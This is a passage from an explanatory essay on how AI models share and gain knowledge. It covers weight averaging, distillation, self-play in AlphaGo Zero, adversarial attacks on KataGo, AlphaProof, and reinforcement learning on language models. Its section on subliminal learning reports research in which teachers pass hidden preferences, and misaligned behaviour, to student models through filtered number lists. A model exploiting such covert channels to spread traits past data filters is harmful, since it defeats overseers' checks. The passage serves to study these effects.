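So averaging lets many machines do the work of one much faster machine. Companies have trained networks this way for years. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes an image network that Google trained for about six months on 100 million labelled images. Many copies of the network worked through different small batches and sent their slopes to a central server, which sent back updated weights.

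Hinton also compares how much information people and machines can share. In an interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits when they average their weights. A sentence contains about 100 bits, according to the notes on another talk in TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*. On these figures, one round of averaging transmits about as much information as ten billion sentences. In *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, the blogger alexiglad puts human communication at 39 to 60 bits per second, and at that rate a trillion bits would take more than 500 years. Hinton's estimates of the machines' advantage range from millions of times more efficient, in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, to billions,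 in a quotation published by Stellar Moments.

These figures measure the size of the messages, which can differ greatly from how much the recipients learn. If one copy reads a new sentence of 100 bits, all its weights may change, and sending those changes could take a trillion bits. But the changes depend only on the sentence and the weights that all the copies already share, so the others could have got the same result by reading the sentence themselves. Averaging saves them from having to do that reading, which is a huge saving if each copy has read a different library.

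A physicist argues in the OhmyNews article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* that Hinton gives the public a false impression that AI copies share what they learn instantly. Chatbots store and reuse parts of earlier conversations, but their weights do not change as they talk to people. The weights mostly change when a company prepares a new version. The physicist adds that copies on different hardware do not calculate in exactly the same way, and that data from one copy may raise a weight while data from another lowers it.

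The point about chatbots is right, so Hinton's argument applies more to how companies train models than to how people use them. The other two problems seem less serious, because ordinary training already handles rounding errors and conflicting changes. But averaging conflicting changes can lose something. If people walk fast in one town and slowly in another, the average weight will suit neither town.

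### Networks that trained apart

Averaging matches training one network on the combined data only when the copies average after every step. If they take thousands of steps first, each copy calculates its later slopes from different weights, and the average of their final weights may be unlike any that the single network would have learned.

Averaging can fail completely for networks that started from different weights, even if they have learned the same thing. Suppose two networks tell cats from cars with two internal units each. In the first network, unit 1 responds to whiskers and raises the "cat" score, with an output weight of +1, and unit 2 responds to wheels and lowers it, with an output weight of −1. The second network has the same units in the opposite order, so it gives identical answers. But in the averaged network, each unit responds half to whiskers and half to wheels, and both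 output weights are zero, so every picture gets the same score.

Swapping the second network's units before averaging would solve the problem here, but large networks may not have units that match so neatly. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that networks have to start out very alike to end up with the same internal structures, unless training on similar data naturally produces them.

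Starting networks from the same weights does not make it easy to combine their specialised knowledge either. Hinton and his co-authors at Google trained 61 specialist networks, starting each from the weights of one general network and then focusing its training on classes that are easy to confuse, such as types of bridge. Running the specialists alongside the general network raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%. However, the researchers had not yet shown that they could put the specialists' knowledge back into a single network.

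### Learning from another network's probabilities

Networks whose weights do not match can still learn from one another's outputs through distillation, even if they differ in size and design. Hinton describes human teaching as distillation too, since a listener learns by predicting the speaker's words.

A teacher network can give its student more information than the right answer alone. Suppose the teacher assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for "dog", 0.09 for "wolf" and 0.01 for "car", while the student currently assigns 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Under the usual loss, training changes the student's score for each class in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability.

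| | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Push from the label "dog" | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Push from the teacher's probabilities | 0 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

Under the label, "wolf" and "car" are equally wrong, but the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities that this particular dog looks a bit like a wolf and hardly at all like a car.

A confident teacher may give the wrong answers probabilities so small that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flatten the probabilities with a number T, called the temperature:

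$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With T at 2, the teacher's 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the probabilities the large one gave to each digit, it made only 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training pictures. It could still learn about 3s from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for other digits. After the researchers corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

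Distillation can also greatly reduce the data a model needs. A speech network trained on about 2,000 hours of recordings classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly. The same design trained on 3% of the data scored 44.5%, but it reached 57.0% when it used the first network's probabilities as targets. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) proves that distilling a model can take far fewer resources than learning the same thing from scratch.

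### Preferences hidden in numbers

A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that nobody meant to pass on. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in April 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that one language model could pass a preference for an animal to another through lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning.

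Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on openly available models. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, for example, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They filtered out any answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats, and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each.

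In the original study, student models named owls over 60% of the time after learning from a teacher model that favoured owls, compared with about 12% without this training, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026), reports that students of a misaligned teacher also produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

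The student needs a close relationship to its teacher. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights, and they proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In a simplified version, the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher then changes by a small amount Δ_T. On any given input, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ_T, where J lists how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small step of size η towards matching those outputs, its own weights change by

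$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

The product of the two changes is positive if the student moved in the teacher's direction and negative if it moved away:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. Training on data about numbers can change the weights in a way that also affects answers about owls. If the student started from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's, so the expression is no longer a square and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem does not predict how much of any particular preference will transfer.

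Later experiments broadly agree with this, though the requirement is not absolute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no meaningful transfer between two families of models, OLMo and Qwen. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between different models, mostly small ones. They also trained control students the same way on numbers from a model with no added preference. When student and teacher came from the same model, 97% of students became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the original training data both differed, 19% did, and their median gain was 0.8 points.

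The effect can also be fragile. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, training raised the rate at which a model named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the rate was only 12.9% when they removed the standard instructions that had preceded every training example. The effect also disappeared when they retrained all the model's weights instead of training a small correction to it. Tang and colleagues, however, retrained all the weights of a small model and the preference still transferred.

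Part of the signal can be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues generated random sequences that used each number as often as the teacher did. In their small Pythia models, these sequences passed on 40–92% of the preference. In OLMo models they passed on only 5–36%, and earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers mostly destroyed the effect. A person could count the numbers and notice that some were unusually common, but could not tell from the count that the teacher liked owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify the preference from the changes in the student's weights, so people with the right tools may be able to find it.

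### Whether sharing creates knowledge

Averaging cannot give the copies anything that was absent from their combined data and starting weights, but the combined data can reveal something that no part of it reveals alone. Suppose a drug doubles the rate of a rare heart problem from 1 patient in 1,000 to 2. Hospitals that each give the drug to 1,000 patients would average one case if it is safe and two if it is not, a difference too small for any one hospital to distinguish from chance. A hundred such hospitals together would average 100 cases or 200, and chance typically shifts the lower figure by only about 10. Pooling their existing records would therefore reveal a danger that nobody had known about.

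People already make discoveries by pooling information. In a meta-analysis, researchers average the results of separate studies, which is much like averaging one weight. They can also pool raw observations from instruments, such as temperature readings from different weather stations. But somebody has to decide beforehand which quantity to measure. Networks can average a trillion weights without anyone naming what each one represents, so they can pool skills that their users could not put into words.

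Distillation can also produce a student that is better than a single teacher. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech networks on the same recordings from different starting weights. The average of their predictions was right for 61.1% of sound segments, compared with 58.9% for an ordinary network, and a single student trained on that average scored 60.8%. The networks had no extra recordings, so the gain came from averaging out some of their individual errors. With a single teacher, the student often falls short. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a teacher's unrelated outputs raised a model's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, still below the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes picked up a related preference more strongly than the one the teacher had.

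Exact copies of a network make the same errors, so if a thousand copies agree on a diagnosis, their agreement is no better evidence than one copy's answer. Doctors who trained at different hospitals make more varied mistakes, and their disagreements can expose an error. Written explanations also help expose errors, because readers can check an author's reasons and reject a bad one. A file of weights contains no stated reasons, so a hospital that receives one has to test the network to find its errors.

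## Learning without human examples

In distillation, a student network usually learns from a teacher that is already better at the task. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had no such teacher and no human games to copy. It began by playing at random, and within three days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The program could use its own lookahead as the teacher, because a network plays better when it looks several moves ahead than when it answers at once.

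### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and returns two outputs. The first, p, gives a probability for every possible move. The second, v, is a single number that estimates whether the player to move will win (1) or lose (−1).

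Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network estimates v for that position, and the program adds the estimate to its running average for every move on the way there. To decide which line to follow, it picks at each step the move with the highest value of

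$$Q + k\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. N_total is the number of simulations that have tried any move from that position, and k is a constant. So the search returns to moves that have turned out well, but also tries moves that the network rated highly and few simulations have explored.

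Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their average results from looking ahead are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.30. With k at 1, the third move gets about 1,420 of the 1,600 simulations despite its low initial probability. The program turns the moves' simulation counts into new probabilities, π, of about 0.09, 0.02 and 0.89.

The program plays both sides of a game in this way until the game ends. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

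$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the predicted result v with the actual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If v was 0.2 and the player won, the term is 0.64. The second term compares the network's probabilities with those from the search. In the example it is 2.73 and would fall to 0.40 if the two matched. The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from fitting the quirks of particular games.

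A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better probabilities to learn from. Apart from the rules, only the final result z comes from outside the program's own estimates. Without z, a search built on bad estimates of v would keep training the network on the same errors.

### Comparisons with programs trained on human games

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. That earlier program had started by learning to predict human experts' moves. But the score overstates the benefit of learning without human games, because DeepMind had also improved the network's design. Two of the changes each added about 600 points to the program's Elo rating, and a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

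DeepMind also trained a network of the new design on human games alone. It predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Master was a stronger opponent and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Master used the same network design and also learned by self-play, but it started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11. The human games evidently gave Master no lasting advantage, though they may not be the whole reason it lost, because it also used some features that people had designed by hand.

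AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to choose some previously unknown variations over them. Human beginners study "ladders", which are long capturing sequences, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. People already knew much of what it learned, although it learned without human examples and in a different order.

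Commentators took move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol for a mistake. By DeepMind's account, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000, but its search selected it anyway. The move is good evidence that lookahead and self-play can take a program beyond human habits. It does not show what a program can do without human examples, because this version of AlphaGo had learned from human games.

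*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied nearly the same method to three games. Its program, AlphaZero, used the same loss function but counted a draw as 0, since chess games often end in a draw. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, a champion chess program that relied on rules refined by human experts. It also won 90 out of 100 games against a leading program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40 at Go.

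AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also independently discovered the twelve openings that people play most often. But it needed 44 million practice games, which would take a person about 5,000 years at one game an hour, around the clock.

### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games but still relied on human knowledge. Its developers gave it the rules and the goal of winning. They also matched its network to the grid of the board, borrowed the network's design from image recognition, and built in the fact that a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry and still played well.

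Human Go players end a game when they agree on who controls which territory, and their usual scoring rules are not well defined if the game ends before the boundaries are settled. DeepMind's program therefore practised under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which can score any final position automatically.

The rules were probably the most valuable thing people supplied, because they amount to a perfect simulator. The program could repeatedly work out exactly where any sequence of moves would lead. Nobody has rules this exact for most of the physical world. Even in a board game, a simulator that got one move in a hundred wrong would complete only about 13% of 200-move games without an error. The search would make this worse, because it looks for lines that turn out well and would tend to find those where the simulator erred in the program's favour.

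### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

A program that has played millions of games against an equally strong opponent can still have simple weaknesses. Mathematicians have proved that players in idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that this does not hold in practice for KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learned by self-play.

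Researchers trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, though it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it is bad at Go and loses to amateurs.

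The attacker's first successful trick depended on the Tromp–Taylor rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. That could be dismissed as a quirk of computer scoring, so the researchers blocked the trick and trained the attacker again. The new attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. Human experts have learned to do this without a computer's help. According to *Vision transformer*, a page from the same research project, the attack also works against other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

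*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added ring positions to the program's practice games. The updated program never lost to the original attacker. For the second, the researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness.

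New attackers beat all three. The table combines their results with figures from the project's pages *Iterated adversarial training* and *Beyond the Board*. KataGo gets stronger with more search, and searching about 64 positions per move is enough to make the December 2023 version superhuman.

| Program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
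| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
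| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences helped, especially when KataGo searched more, but did not remove the weakness. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and a person would find them no harder to handle than the original. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot take one back because of the rule against repeating a position.

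Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program whose only opponent shares its habits may never reach the positions that would expose a mistaken idea. This resembles distribution shift, except that the rules of the game have not changed. KataGo's knowledge is superhuman in the positions that strong play tends to produce, but worse than an amateur's in some others.

### Proofs instead of games

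A proof checker can serve the same purpose as the rules of Go. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. At each point, Lean displays what is known and what remains to be proved, and the user applies a "tactic", a small program that takes the proof one step further.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof treats theorem proving as a one-player game. A network suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a tree search explores the suggestions. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so training favours short proofs. When the search finds a proof that Lean accepts, the network learns from it, as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from finished games.

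Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position from which a program can reach everything else. The AlphaProof team therefore used a language model to translate about a million problems written by people into about 80 million formal statements. Some of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could practise trying to prove or disprove.

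AlphaProof also used far more human material than AlphaGo Zero. Before reinforcement learning, its network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. After that, it learned from proofs it had found itself.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. A companion system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to four out of six, a score equivalent to a silver medal. The computation took days, much longer than contestants get. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on those first. On two sets of test problems, this raised the share solved by 15 percentage points compared with a long search alone. AlphaProof still has limitations with other kinds of difficult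 problem, according to Nature Asia (2025).

Language models can also learn from verifiers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek skipped the common first stage of showing the model worked solutions to imitate. Instead, it applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, rewarding it when its final answer was correct. The model therefore had to find its own way of working through the problems. But people had selected the questions and supplied the answers, and pretraining had already exposed the model to much human reasoning.

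Zhao and colleagues went further by having the model set its own problems. Each problem involves a short program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The model sees two of these and has to work out the third. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

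One model both sets and solves the problems. If it solves a problem in a fraction r of its attempts, its reward for having set the problem is

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r = 0 \text{ or } r = 1 \\ 1 - r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model gets a reward of 0.875 for setting a problem that it solves once in eight attempts, and 0.5 for one that it solves half the time. It gets no reward for problems that it always or never solves, since it would learn little from them. As the model improves, it has to set harder problems to get the same reward.

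Averaged over mathematics and programming tests, the resulting model scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on questions chosen by people. Practice on programs also raised mathematics scores, by 10.9 points for one model and 15.2 for another. This is some evidence against Reed's view that skills transfer poorly between tasks, although programming and mathematics are closely related.

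The word "zero" means something different in each of these names. AlphaGo Zero used no human games at any stage. R1-Zero used no worked solutions during reinforcement learning, and Absolute Zero used no human questions at that stage either. Both language models had already learned from huge amounts of human text. Larger starting models also gained more from Absolute Zero's training (5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for three sizes), which might mean the training mostly draws on what the models learned in pretraining.

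### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of a model's k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one but eliminates its small chance of solving the other.

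| | Problem 1, per attempt | Problem 2, per attempt | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better when each model gets one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts the original solves nearly every problem and the trained model solves only half. Yue and colleagues report this pattern across several families of models and several training methods. They conclude that the reasoning the trained models used was already present in the originals, and that training made successful reasoning more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

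Giving the original model many attempts can make it look better than it is, because some of its successes may be lucky guesses. In one American competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. For problems like these, someone has to read the reasoning as well as check the answer.

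Saying that reasoning was "already present" is also problematic, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and so, in a trivial sense, contains every proof. AlphaGo Zero's random starting network could likewise, in principle, have played any of the games it later won. The important question is whether anyone could find the solution in a realistic number of attempts. If a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. Training that raises the success rate for each step to 95% will raise the rate for the whole proof to about 36%. One could describe this as bringing out an existing ability or adding a new one, but the distinction makes little difference to anyone who wants the proof.

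*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains both with one attempt per problem and with 256. The method uses many attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the teacher introduced. It worked on models from three families. Because the new reasoning came at least partly from the teacher, the result shows that training can extend a model's range but is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can do so alone.

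AlphaProof's results are harder to explain as merely bringing out abilities the network already had. By the end of its training, it could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. This comparison resembles Yue's test but had the opposite result. The difference could be due to the amount of computation used in training, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days, to the 80 million training problems, or to the tree search, which found proofs that the network would not have produced directly.

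The dispute was still open in 2026. The curriculum paper, from June of that year, itself says that the usual methods often produce the narrow range Yue and colleagues found. The evidence so far suggests that short training on a fixed set of questions mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Training with search, harder problems or outside guidance can probably do more. In games, reinforcement learning can create ability from nothing, so the limit seems to lie in how people have applied it to language models.

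### The mathematics of 2026

Claims that AI has solved open problems need checking for novelty as well as correctness. In October 2025, OpenAI staff said that its GPT-5 model had solved ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that Bloom had missed.

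On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related claimed results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. On average, each result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid chatbot.

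Lean had checked about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's own repository. The rest are proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and OpenAI acknowledges that some may be wrong. Within a day the company withdrew three papers over a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error.

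The manuscripts include claimed results on famous problems. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Another is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. When International Business Times reported on the release, mathematicians had not confirmed either result, and the independent panel that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

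Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era for mathematics. Others complained that they could not follow the papers. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

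Lean confirms that a proof's conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions, but a person still has to check that these mean what mathematicians think they mean. If a definition accidentally describes objects that cannot exist, any statement about all such objects is true but worthless. Checking the definitions and assumptions is much less work than checking a long proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that mathematicians have to judge whether a result matters.

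Lean cannot show where the ideas in a proof came from, either. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The company said its model took 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the proof could still be valid, but it would be poor evidence that a machine can reach such results without people.

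Some mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the 4,000 problems itself, because those problems seem too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If they are right, this would resemble Absolute Zero, but with research problems. It would also strengthen the case that training can take a model beyond what people have written, though it would not show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Outsiders cannot run Yue's test on the model because OpenAI has not released it.

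### Cheap and reliable checking

All these successes depend on a check that is quick and almost never wrong. AlphaProof practised on 80 million formal statements. A mathematician who spent one minute judging each of them would have needed 152 years without a break. Mathematicians now face a smaller version of this problem with the manuscripts that Lean has not checked, each of which may take an expert weeks to check.

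A checker's reliability matters most when right answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, it will accept 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so about 91% of the rewards will go to mistakes, and training will teach the model to make more of them. A 99% accurate checker, though good enough for many purposes, would do more harm than good here.

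Games, formal proofs and short programs have checks that avoid this problem. Silver and Sutton's proposal to reward agents for measured effects in the world would need comparable checks for other subjects, where checking is often slow or unreliable.

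## How much can be inferred from data already at hand

Even where new answers are slow to check, a machine might learn more from observations that people have already made. The boldest version of this idea is Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, from his essay *That Alien Message* (2008). The essay is built around a story in which the stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid like a frame of film. The next frame arrives ten years later. The people in the story are much cleverer than real people and have plenty of time. They work out from the first frame that it may show objects in five-dimensional space, and they infer much of the physics of the aliens' world from the next two. The aliens think far more slowly and do not suspect how much they have revealed.

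Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He therefore expects a superintelligence with a webcam to think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps only as a hypothesis "under direct consideration" and not its leading one. He says it might even guess the theory from one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

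### An ideal learner

Yudkowsky's yardstick is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are computer programs, each of which prints a sequence of bits. A program explains the observations if its output begins with them. Before seeing any data, the learner gives a program p that is ℓ(p) bits long the weight

$$w(p) = 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

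so a program that is ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times its weight. The learner discards every program whose output conflicts with what it has seen, and predicts whichever next bit has more of the remaining weight behind it.

If a program of 8,000 bits prints exactly what the learner is going to see, a learner using this method makes at most 8,000 mistakes, however long it goes on. Whenever the learner guesses wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong too, so discarding them at least halves the total. With a suitable way of writing programs, the total starts at no more than 1. It can never fall below the weight of the correct program, which is 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, so it can be halved at most 8,000 times.

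One reader in the later debate guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits). An uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than 7 million bits, so by bit count alone, three frames would be more than enough.

But most of those bits don't help. Yudkowsky himself points out that repeated information counts only once, and that a learner can't use a bit to learn about a quantity with which it has no correlation. Three frames of one apple largely repeat each other. The correct program has to print the pictures, so it must describe a planet, an apple, a light source and a camera as well as the laws of physics. Another reader argued that describing these objects would take far more bits than the laws. After three frames, a learner might do better with a program that describes patches of colour and contains no physics.

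Nobody can build this learner, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all. Program length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when data keep arriving but could matter a great deal after three frames. So Solomonoff induction is an upper limit on what a learner could infer, and Yudkowsky would bet that not even a superintelligence will come close to it.

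### What a webcam can see of gravity

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a decent one after a frame of an apple and a frame of grass. He argues that a webcam could not supply the evidence for either.

Newton's law implies that two apples attract each other. For apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

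$$F = \frac{Gm^2}{r^2} = \frac{(6.67\times10^{-11})(0.1)^2}{(0.5)^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}$$

and dividing by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's own figure is more than ten times too small because he left out the division. In empty space, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, where he says five days, and in ten seconds each would move about 1.3 nanometres, where he says about a tenth of a nanometre.

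Even with the correction, the webcam could not detect the apples' attraction to each other. One pixel might cover a millimetre, nearly a million times the distance each apple moves towards the other. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger than the pull between the two apples. The webcam shows two apples falling side by side at the same rate and not moving towards each other. To a learner that has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract.

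General relativity is harder still to detect. Astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century (titotal says 38) more than Newton's theory could explain. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. They later confirmed that the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, which they could measure only during an eclipse. Three ordinary video frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple falls about two centimetres. Over that time, the two theories' predictions of the apple's position differ by much less than the width of an atom.

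Other explanations fit the frames just as well. The camera could be inside an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. The scene could also be a simulation. titotal reveals that his pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that included neither theory of gravity.

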